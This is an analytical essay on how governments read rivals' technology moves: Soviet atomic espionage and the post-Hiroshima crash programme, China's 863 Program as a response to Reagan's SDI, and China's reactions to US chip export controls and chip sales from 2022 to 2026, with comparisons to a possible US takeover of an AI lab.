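The most valuable technical information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944. Fuchs explained why plutonium, the other possible bomb material, could not be shot together like uranium. Its atoms split spontaneously too often, so the designers had to surround it with ordinary explosives that squeezed it from all sides. Kurchatov's team could not have measured this because it had no plutonium to test. In June 1945, Fuchs supplied a detailed description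 of the bomb. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Corporation's summary of Holloway's book, puts the earliest date for a Soviet bomb without espionage at 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture" of the Manhattan Project by the beginning of 1945. The Soviet project was still tiny. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. In a letter to Beria on 29 September 1944, Kurchatov called the work abroad "colossal" and the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, translated by the Wilson Center). The project began to move faster after Beria took charge at the end of the year, but Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people at most in early 1945. In May 1945,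 after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people at the laboratory, including support staff.

### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the decree

The Soviet agents also reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July 1945 and expected it to explode with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected. Eight days later, at the Potsdam conference outside Berlin, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force.

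Witnesses disagreed about how Stalin replied when Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Truman recalled that Stalin hoped he would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only a thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a silent nod. Stalin certainly knew what Truman meant, because he had signed memoranda expanding his own atomic project. In memoirs written long afterwards, three Soviet participants said he privately told them to speed up their work or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. His military orders, however, did not change. The Soviet Union was about to enter the war against Japan in return for territory and rights that the Western Allies had promised, so Stalin would have had reason to hurry if he expected the bomb to end that war within weeks.

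According to Holloway, after an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin brought the attack on Japanese forces forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he had joined it. This is the best evidence that the use of the bomb surprised him. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew the Americans planned to use the bomb on Japan. According to the Carnegie Corporation's summary, Fuchs had reported that they planned to do so if the test succeeded, but Holloway's statement deserves more weight because it is later and followed much declassification.

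On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. The decree (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945, in translation) set up a Special Committee of nine under Beria that could issue instructions to every government department. Stalin moved the munitions minister to head a new directorate that would run the laboratories and factories. No outside body could interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it without special permission. The decree also gave Beria control of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and authorized uranium mining in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries.

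Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic programme, about half of them finding and mining uranium, mainly in East Germany and the Soviet Union. Many of the labourers were prisoners. The Soviet Union made this effort after losing 26 or 27 million people in the war.

The bombing of Hiroshima resolved the doubts that espionage had left open. It was an index in Jervis's sense, because a hostile service can't fake a destroyed city the way it can fake a report. The bombing also made the earlier reports more believable, since the device they described had now worked. Even so, Khariton's team checked every part of Fuchs's description because they could not be sure all of it was reliable.

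Stalin also drew political conclusions, though these rested largely on his own assumptions. He did not expect an American attack soon and was demobilizing his army, but he feared that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate terms in Europe and Asia. He therefore wanted a bomb quickly, and until he had one he wanted Soviet diplomats to seem impossible to intimidate. Holloway doubts that advance notice would have changed the decision to seek a bomb quickly. He thinks a frank statement at Potsdam might have done less damage to later relations, although he concedes that Stalin could have taken it as a threat.

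### Why the wartime project stayed small

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe their spies. Beria suspected that the Cambridge agents' material was too good to be true, and a Soviet intelligence officer later wrote that Beria thought the enemy was trying to trick the country into wasting resources. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* gives a similar account and adds that later material from Cairncross and a source inside the British project eased some of his doubts. Shamberg says Stalin also dismissed the first reports as disinformation.

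An academic review titled *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* objects that Beria started and directed the atomic espionage himself and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. The two accounts are compatible, because Beria could have doubted the reports and still sensibly collected more of them. Asking a spy for more documents takes little effort, and he would only have needed to believe the reports before building factories.

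The demands of the war explain the delay well up to 1943, but less well as the fighting eased. The MAUD report arrived when German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Stalin ordered the feasibility study during the Battle of Stalingrad. Kurchatov wondered whether he should work on something that could not be ready in time to help. Germany surrendered in May 1945, yet the request to Stalin that month was still for a few hundred people. Preparations for the war with Japan continued, but they had little need for nuclear physicists.

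A shortage of uranium limited Kurchatov's work. The first mining target, set for 1943, was 4 tons of uranium salts a year. In 1945 a Soviet search party in Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov credited with saving a year on his first experimental reactor. Even generous government support, then, could not have given him a working reactor in 1943 or 1944. But the shortage was partly a result of the project's low priority. In August 1945 Stalin launched the crash programme although Moscow still did not know where it would get enough uranium, and his officials found the large East German deposits in 1946 because they had finally searched for uranium.

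The war and the uranium shortage explain why the Soviet Union could not build a bomb early, but not why its effort was no larger in the summer of 1945. Doubt explains that, if it includes doubt about the bomb's importance as well as suspicion of forged documents. By then Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project, but they had not grasped that one bomb could destroy a city and change the bargaining over the peace. Japan's surrender in mid-August also freed resources, so the timing alone does not prove that Hiroshima changed their minds, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the project suddenly took priority over everything else.

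According to one assessment of Holloway's chapter *Stalin and Intelligence*, Stalin was right to be wary of the atomic reports, whereas his similar caution before the German invasion nearly led to disaster. That judgment is defensible for the years when the country was fighting for survival, but harder to defend for 1945, when it had the resources for a larger start on uranium.

### A bomb and a product on sale

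Unlike the Manhattan Project, an AI lab makes products that its customers can use. Before August 1945, nobody in Moscow could examine an atomic bomb, and every claim about one came through a spy who might have been deceived. Chinese engineers can test released American models, so for those models they have the proof that Soviet leaders lacked until Hiroshima. In this respect, the release of ChatGPT was more like Hiroshima than a change in a lab's ownership would be.

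Once Soviet intelligence knew that Britain and the United States were building a uranium bomb, it also knew the bomb's purpose. Government control of an AI lab would not reveal Washington's purpose in the same way.

Secrecy is also harder to interpret in a commercial industry. Companies routinely withhold technical details from competitors, so a missing paper on training methods reveals little about what the state is doing. The sudden withdrawal of a product used by millions would be much more conspicuous than the gap Flyorov found, and Beijing would not need an informant to notice it. But if officials kept later models off the market, Chinese analysts could not test them. They would depend on spies and on what American officials chose to say, much as Beria did, and would have to decide how much of it to believe.

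## Reagan's missile defence plan and China's 863 Program, 1983 to 1986

Beijing could learn about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from public sources. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced on television that American scientists would look for a way to destroy nuclear missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. The plan needed sensors to detect a launch, weapons, possibly in space, to hit the missiles, and computers to coordinate them. Journalists called it Star Wars. The administration expected to spend $20 billion to $40 billion on it over about a decade, although nobody knew whether it would work.

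Three years later, in March 1986, four Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, urging him to invest in advanced technology. By November the government had launched the 863 Program, named for the year and month of the letter. Chinese popular histories usually begin the story with Reagan's speech. But Chinese leaders had known for decades that the United States was ahead, so it is not obvious what they could have learned from the speech.

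### How Chinese analysts read the speech

Chinese strategists did not expect the system to threaten China soon. According to an archive's summary of a Cold War study, *Views of Chinese Military and Civilian Analysts on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023), they thought they would have 20 to 30 years to develop countermeasures. They particularly feared a Soviet shield, because Moscow had its own missile defence programme and China's nuclear force was small enough for such a shield to neutralize it.

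The analysts read SDI mainly in political terms. They thought the balance between the superpowers had given China a stable period to modernize, and they questioned whether Washington sincerely wanted nuclear disarmament. But they credited SDI with forcing Soviet negotiators back to arms control talks. They also saw an opportunity, because Moscow was preoccupied with stopping the American plan and might therefore be more willing to improve relations with China.

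They also worried that China would miss out on the technology that SDI research produced, and they thought China might join European research projects instead. Even if missile defence failed, the research could still yield better lasers, computers and materials.

China publicly objected to the plan. *The U.S. "Star Wars" Program and the Transformation of China's National Defense Strategy* (Zhan Xin, 2024) says that Beijing at first opposed carrying the superpower arms race into outer space, then quickly changed its position after the scientists wrote to the leadership. "Changed" may be too strong, since a government can oppose weapons in space and still fund its own research. Zhan also argues that the 863 Program hastened China's shift from preparing for an early, large nuclear war to planning for local wars. But that shift may instead have encouraged the program. Deng had told his generals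 in June 1985 that a world war was unlikely for some time, and he was already cutting the army by a million men. This outlook would have made it easier for him to fund research that would take decades to produce results.

### A technology drive that began without SDI

On 9 October 1983, less than seven months after Reagan's speech, Premier Zhao Ziyang told senior officials that a "New Technological Revolution" would transform production around the turn of the century. He drew on *The Third Wave* by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* and Japanese reports on technology. Toffler had suggested that poor countries might skip some stages of industrialization. Zhao was thinking mostly of computers and genetic engineering, and he set up two research groups to work out what China should do.

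Party conservatives attacked Toffler's ideas as a rival to Marxism, and the authorities temporarily banned his book, but the policy work continued. In March 1985 the Central Committee decided to reform the management of science. Zhao said in a speech printed in Beijing Review (1985) that the reform should rally scientists and technicians behind modernization and apply their research to the economy. Du Xiangwan, who later led the 863 Program's expert group on lasers, writes in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* (2019) that the programme carried out the spirit of this decision.

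Deng had also learned from experience that China could not rely on buying advanced technology. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a history of China's space programme, describes his decision in 1978 to buy a communications satellite from the United States rather than wait for Chinese engineers to build one. The Chinese negotiators wanted a new satellite that would include some Chinese parts, but the Americans offered one that Hughes had built for a customer who could not take delivery. The deal fell through when China's telecommunications ministry discovered that it did not have the money. The failure helped convince China's scientific leaders that they would never obtain genuinely advanced space technology from abroad. China put its own satellite into the intended orbit in April 1984.

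### The scientists' letter

Some Chinese scientists still wanted a human spaceflight programme after Deng cancelled the country's project in August 1978. The project had barely survived for years without proper funding, and Deng said that China should stay out of the space race and concentrate on practical satellites. In July 1985 the space ministry held a symposium in Hebei province on a possible space station. The participants also discussed how China might respond to SDI, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021). Ren Xinmin, who had led the failed negotiations with the Americans and then the design of the Chinese satellite project, told them that China must have its own manned programme and station, or the gap with other space powers would widen.

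The wider dispute was over whether China should invest heavily in high technology at once or build up the economy first and borrow foreign inventions in the meantime, according to Kankanews, a Shanghai broadcaster's news site. One night in February 1986 Chen Fangyun, a radio engineer, visited the optical physicist Wang Daheng, and they talked until morning. They then drafted a proposal with the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and Yang Jiachi, a specialist in space technology and automation. All four were veterans of China's weapons and space programmes.

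The letter reached Deng on 3 March. It described fierce international competition on both sides of the Iron Curtain and asked the state to follow new technologies with the money and people it could spare, instead of waiting ten or fifteen years until China was richer. In *863计划* (2019), the journalist Liu Zhaohui summarizes two further arguments, that China could not buy real high technology and that it would find it hard to recover from a late start. The letter also asked the state to use its existing high-technology specialists, which was sensible advice, though it came from men whose own institutes stood to benefit.

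Deng answered on 5 March that the proposal was very important and that the government should decide on it without delay. His note ordered a review and put Zhao in charge, and he did not approve a plan until October. The version that Liu and Kankanews quote leaves Zhao out, as do many foreign histories. Zhao lost his post in 1989 after opposing martial law, and the Party largely removed him from its account of the decade. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution".

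Documents about Zhao that emerged in 2016 show that the 863 Program grew out of work he had directed since 1983. Leaving him out distorts the role of SDI, because the programme then looks like a sudden response to foreign events and a brilliant letter. The four scientists used his phrase, "the New Technological Revolution", in their letter. Papers about Zhao may exaggerate his importance, but his October 1983 speech came well before the letter.

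### What the programme paid for

The State Council held seven meetings and consulted more than 200 experts before settling on 15 projects in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Kankanews credits the programme with China's Dawning high-performance computers, among other things. Some of its claims are too generous. For example, it lists the first collision at Beijing's particle collider, which engineers had begun building in 1984, two years before the programme started.

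Wang Ganchang had suggested 200 million yuan a year, but the leadership approved 10 billion yuan in total. Kankanews compares this with a twentieth of all state spending that year, which is misleading because the money was for many years of research. Spread evenly to 2000, it would come to about 700 million yuan a year, more than three times what Wang had suggested. At 1986 exchange rates the total was worth roughly $3 billion, far less than Washington expected to spend on SDI.

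China was clearly not copying SDI. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology, which has no use in missile defence, and about a quarter to information technology. Du gives the guiding principle as limited goals, with military and civilian work combined and civilian work first. But the programme did have a military part. Zhao opened a planning meeting on 22 March by discussing research on space weapons that was already under way. Kankanews names one of the seven fields as "advanced defence", where CERNET's *High and New Technology* (2001) and most other accounts list lasers. Reagan's influence is easiest to see in the laser and space projects, though it did not settle every argument there. Du quotes Wang Daheng recalling that sceptics had wanted to stop the laser project until a national review endorsed it.

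Historians disagree about how much the programme owed to the military. The political scientist Evan Feigenbaum argues in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) that a uniquely military approach to development became embedded in Communist China. His earlier *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (1999) credits the bomb makers with remaking Beijing's priorities and institutions. The material on Zhao gives more weight to officials concerned mainly with economic growth. These views can be reconciled, because the weapons scientists had prestige, experience of running large projects and access to Deng, while Zhao's offices had spent more than two years on an economic case for new technology.

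RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) goes further and presents the letter as a warning that militarization had crippled civilian science. The letter put civilian needs first, but Liu and Kankanews describe it mainly as an appeal to keep up with foreign competitors.

### What was new to Beijing

Beijing learned very little about American capability from Reagan's speech, which described a research goal. Prominent American scientists said openly that the system would not protect anyone. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* (Kogut), the physicist John Kogut reports that nearly 7,000 researchers had pledged to refuse SDI money, including almost 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 physics departments. On 12 March 1986, nine days after the Chinese letter, another group of American scientists began circulating an open letter to Congress. According to the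 National Library of Medicine's summary, the letter complained that SDI had grown without proper technical and policy scrutiny. Chinese physicists could follow this dispute, and they did not need SDI to know that China was behind. In *China Cannot Advance Without Science*, Deng (1986) admitted to foreign visitors that October that China was behind, while calling himself a layman in science.

The speech revealed somewhat more about American priorities, showing that Washington was willing to spend very large sums on advanced research in peacetime and to justify them by national security. Chinese science administrators noticed the spending. In a survey of foreign science policy, the journal *中国科学基金* (1989) reported that American defence research spending had risen from $15.1 billion to $39.9 billion to support SDI, and that the federal share of all research funding had risen from half to 69.3%.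 This was useful information, but it fitted Beijing's existing view of Reagan, who had promised to restore American strength.

If either kind of news had been decisive, Beijing would probably have acted before 1986. The three-year gap is not conclusive, though, because other governments were also slow. France proposed Eureka, a programme of joint research in civilian technology, in the spring of 1985, and 17 West European countries joined it that year. Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, adopted its own long-term technology programme in December. Japan also had a ten-year plan. The Chinese scientists therefore wrote within months of Europe's responses, when SDI had only recently begun to receive substantial funding.

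Eureka may have helped the scientists' case more than SDI did. China was not trying to build a missile shield, and an opponent of their plan could dismiss SDI as a superpower extravagance. It was harder to dismiss Eureka, in which a dozen or more countries with no such ambitions had decided they could not leave high technology to the Americans and the Japanese.

The evidence best supports the view that SDI gave the scientists an opportunity to win an argument at home. The dispute over spending, Zhao's search for a technology policy and the disappointment over the satellite all came before their letter, which added a reason to spend the money immediately. However, much of the evidence comes from accounts that celebrate the four men, and Deng did not explain which of their arguments had persuaded him. He may have already wanted such a programme and welcomed the letter as a reason to start it.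 In that case, too, foreign competition served mainly to justify a decision that had domestic causes. Without Reagan, China would probably still have had some national technology programme by the late 1980s, though perhaps one that started later than 1986 and had less money for lasers and space.

### When the technology fails

The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office with one that concentrated on shorter-range missiles. China nonetheless continued the 863 Program, adding marine technology as an eighth field in 1996, until the government merged it into a new national research plan in 2016.

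The 863 Program survived SDI's failure because the case for it had never depended on missile defence working. The scientists had argued that rival countries were investing heavily and that China could not buy the results, and both claims remained true. In Fearon's terms, US spending was a more credible signal than Reagan's promise of a missile shield. A Chinese official could doubt every technical claim in Reagan's speech and still conclude that American laboratories would be better equipped in ten years.

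An American announcement can therefore lead to a Chinese programme without changing anyone's mind in Beijing, provided that some people there already want the programme, a leader is willing to listen and some money is available. AlphaGo's victory and the White House reports gave advocates of Chinese AI a similar opening in 2016, before the national AI plan. An American official who saw a large Chinese programme appear soon after the US nationalized a lab could easily assume that the takeover had shocked China's leaders, when it had only helped some of their subordinates win a budget dispute.

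## US chip export controls and company blacklists since 2022

When Washington issued export controls on 7 October 2022, it named China as the target, listed what China could no longer freely buy and gave its reasons. Reagan's missile shield, by contrast, was aimed at the Soviet Union, and Chinese analysts studied it as third parties. With the export controls, Beijing had to decide whether to believe the stated reasons and whether the controls revealed anything the text left out.

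### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, began by restricting two companies. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, mentions notices from late August 2022 that limited what the chip designers Nvidia and AMD could ship to China. In October, the Bureau extended the restrictions to the whole industry.

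The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the main changes. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, in practice those used to train AI models, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply plants in China that made advanced chips, defined as processors of 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips) and flash memory with 128 or more layers. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", while those for foreign-owned plants got a case-by-case review. Some of the rules covered products that foreign companies made with American technology. Others barred Americans, including individual engineers, from helping the restricted plants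 without a licence. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the combined result an "effective embargo" in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rules mainly on military grounds. The Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a human rights concern. It mentioned AI as one use of these computers and noted China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

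The Bureau also said it restricted the whole country instead of particular buyers because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, made it hard for Americans to know whether they were helping a weapons programme. Its existing limits on such help to foreign programmes generally applied only if they knew. The new restrictions therefore cut off Chinese companies with no military customers as well as the weapons laboratories.

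### Tightening, then selling

Nvidia soon designed slower versions of its chips for China that fell just under the limits. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with a new test of computing power. A companion rule, the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking machinery. In a later notice the Bureau said that both rules were meant to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

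The next round, in December 2024, added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and extended the controls to more foreign-made goods, as the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) indicates. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarized the round's aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its own chip industry. These aims were considerably broader than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide and for the weights of the most capable models.

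In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It suspended the Diffusion Rule in May, allowed H20 sales again in July, and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 in December. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in favour of stricter controls, reports that Commerce replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and that the government negotiated a 25% share of the revenue. Officials later approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

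The US tightened its chip controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, and the commentary cites research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these rentals supplied a quarter of China's AI computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That unit is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200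 chips. Frontier labs train on tens of thousands of such chips or more, so the limit is far below what a Chinese competitor would want to rent.

The rule covers some renting as well as the hardware, contrary to the commentary's complaint. A data centre that already has the chips must get permission if it later starts to serve large Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously told companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. The firm's lawyers think the new rule appears to claim authority over the service itself, which the Bureau had earlier asked Congress to provide.

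The rule also permanently repealed the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the licence requirement for model weights, which the government had never enforced.

### Blacklists and copied models

While Commerce was licensing chips to Chinese companies, the Pentagon was putting some of the same companies on the list of "Chinese military companies" that US law requires it to publish. After the list was updated in June 2026, *Time to end the absurd farce of the US 'military companies blacklist'* (2026), a Global Times editorial on People's Daily Online, counted 188 entities in fields from AI and electric cars to medicines. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were among them. The list has modest legal effects. China Daily's *Pentagon abuses power for suppression* (2026) concedes that it mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy and discourages investors.

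In July 2026, American officials threatened stronger penalties, saying they would investigate Chinese AI companies for distilling American models and might impose sanctions for theft of intellectual property. Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the threats "typical acts of AI hegemony" and claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models too. The spokesperson also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models.

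Washington did impose sanctions on 19 October, but for a different kind of copying. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists funds linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. It blocks their property and bars American banks from lending any of them more than $10 million a year. The State Department connected MiraclePlus to Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a company founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets and that MiraclePlus denied investing in his company.

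The sanctions therefore do not show that Washington was ready to punish distillation. They also reveal little about the Chinese state. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges after the jury's verdict and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. The Justice Department is appealing.

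### What Beijing did in return

China's statements about these measures differ little in tone, so they are a poor guide to how seriously it took each one. After the June list, the Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute and strong countermeasures", according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions that froze assets and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the ministry as promising "all necessary measures", a slightly milder phrase. The ministry also hoped that the United States would make good use of the two countries' new dialogue on AI.

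China's actions varied much more. On 12 December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the October rules. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and the complaint had no effect.

China then put pressure on American companies. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix sold similar chips, so China could punish Micron with little harm to itself.

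China had more leverage in minerals, because it refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its germanium, two metals used in specialized chips and optical equipment. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters of either metal would need a licence from August. It announced controls on graphite on 20 October, three days after the US tightened its chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the next round of US rules took effect, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended that ban until 27 November 2026.

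The largest sums went into replacing foreign chips. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. Those raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019.

Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the American chips they could still get. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials pressed large technology companies to avoid it. That November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips and that some had to remove foreign ones already installed.

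### Lost supply and new beliefs

China's response when the H20 came back on sale in July 2025 helps show whether the controls changed Beijing's beliefs. A government that only wanted chips would have welcomed the H20, but China's government steered buyers away from it. This suggests that it expected Washington to cut the supply again, or feared what an American chip might do inside a Chinese data centre. China's search for other suppliers doesn't show a change in beliefs, because a country that loses a supplier will look for another whatever it thinks of the supplier's motives.

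Beijing may have had other reasons to refuse the H20. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers needed customers, and Beijing may have been holding out for a better chip. Washington approved the H200, which was much better, five months later. Still, protecting Chinese chipmakers in a way that hurts Chinese AI companies makes sense only if Beijing doubts the foreign supply will last.

The companies mostly behaved as though they had simply lost a supplier. They bought the chips the rules allowed, rented others abroad or turned to smugglers. The commentary cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing. The state was also looking for chips, and the commentary says the Ministry of State Security has formally made evading the controls on AI technology a national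 priority. Officials in Beijing could want American chips for the leading AI companies and Chinese chips everywhere else, and different ministries may have wanted different things.

The investment fund is weaker evidence of new beliefs than its size suggests. China started it in 2014, eight years before the October rules, because it already considered dependence on foreign chips dangerous. By the second phase, Washington had blacklisted Huawei. The October rules probably made the third phase larger and more urgent, but its purpose was not new.

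China's mineral controls were retaliation and a means of bargaining, as their timing and suspension show. They had little to do with supply, since they gave China no chips. A government can retaliate without having learned anything new, because it wants the next American measure to be more damaging to the United States.

China did borrow from the American controls in one rule. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, that covered some products made abroad. It said it would review case by case any exports for use in processors of 14 nanometres or below, memory of 256 or more layers, or AI research with potential military uses. These categories closely resemble those in the Bureau's October 2022 controls. China suspended this rule too after the two presidents met, but by then its officials had treated advanced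 chips and AI as strategic goods in their own regulations.

### Intent and military use

The chip controls left Beijing with little doubt that Washington wanted to limit China's AI. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The campaign against Huawei had begun in 2019, so Xi had probably believed for years that Washington wanted to hold China back before he complained of containment. The controls extended the dispute from particular companies to the whole country, and any Chinese official who had hoped that Washington objected only to Huawei could no longer think so.

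Chinese officials have consistently described Washington's national security rationale as a pretext for commercial suppression. The Global Times editorial on the June list argues that Washington treats "Chinese technology as a whole" as an arena of competition. The December 2024 rules lend some support to this view, since impairing an entire chip industry goes well beyond denying computers to the army. But national security and commercial suppression are compatible aims, because a government that believes AI will decide wars has a military reason to slow its rival's commercial AI.

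The controls mainly confirmed what Chinese defence specialists had written about AI's military character since at least AlphaGo's victory in 2016. They added an official American statement, in a binding regulation, that Washington saw AI the same way. The China Daily editorial made the point more sharply in June 2026, arguing that the US now saw chips, AI and cloud computing as strategic assets with military implications, and saw the distinction between civilian and military technology as fading.

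The export controls had already shown Beijing that Washington regarded AI as a military technology, so seizing a US lab would not reveal that. But the controls concerned what China could buy, and did not establish whether American labs took orders from the American military. Nvidia's persistent efforts to sell to China gave Beijing reason to think that American companies and the government often wanted different things.

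### What the controls left open about timelines

The Bureau's October 2022 text contains no forecast of AGI and appeared some weeks before ChatGPT. The Bureau cited an "urgent need" for the equipment rules, which allowed it to skip the usual public comment period. But it gave China's military conduct as the reason for the urgency, and agencies often claim urgency to avoid delay.

The choice of targets is somewhat more informative. Restrictions on finished chips affect a rival within months, while restrictions on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect, because existing plants can keep running and China can try to develop its own machines. A government that expected AGI within two years would still restrict chips, but it would gain less from restricting the machines. Washington restricted both from the start, which suggests that it was preparing for a long competition, or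 at least did not want to rely on the competition being short.

The October rules were weak evidence that Washington expected AGI soon, because a government worried about missiles and supercomputers had nearly as much reason to issue them. Suppose, for illustration, that Washington had a 60% chance of issuing the rules if it expected AGI within a few years and a 50% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a Chinese analyst who had put the chance that Washington expected AGI soon at 20% would raise it only to 23%.

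The later sales would lower the analyst's estimate. If expecting AGI soon would make Washington half as likely to sell H200s, his estimate would fall from 23% to 13%. He should be cautious even about this, since an official could believe AGI is imminent and still think that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology.

The January 2025 rule on model weights was potentially better evidence, because a government has more reason to require licenses to export weights if it thinks the models themselves are dangerous or decisive. But Biden's officials wrote the rule, and Trump's never enforced it. Its repeal in November 2026 might mean that the White House expected less from the next models, or only that it disliked a Biden rule.

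The wording of official announcements had become unreliable too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the repeal, refers throughout to "super intelligence (SI) chips". The rule covers chips such as the H100, which had been on the market since 2022. The phrase was apparently just a new official name for AI, so an analyst who took it as a forecast would be misled.

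### Did the sales make American intent harder to read?

One could object that Beijing cannot have a settled view of American intent when Washington banned a chip in April 2025, allowed its sale in July and approved a better one in December. On this view, China learned from the 2022 controls that the United States meant to hold it back, but the sales of 2025 and 2026 undid much of that lesson.

The sales did make it harder to know how much Washington would give up to hold China back. A government that takes a quarter of the revenue from restricted chip sales is evidently willing to relax some controls for money. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that the president was more willing to trade than the officials around him, and that they could bargain for further concessions.

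Chinese officials had less reason to conclude that the United States had stopped wanting to stay ahead. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on American television that China was not getting the best chips, and that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. His remarks gave Beijing a strong argument for refusing the H20. Restrictions on chipmaking machinery also stayed largely in place despite the sales, and within a year the Pentagon had expanded its blacklist and the November rule had limited renting.

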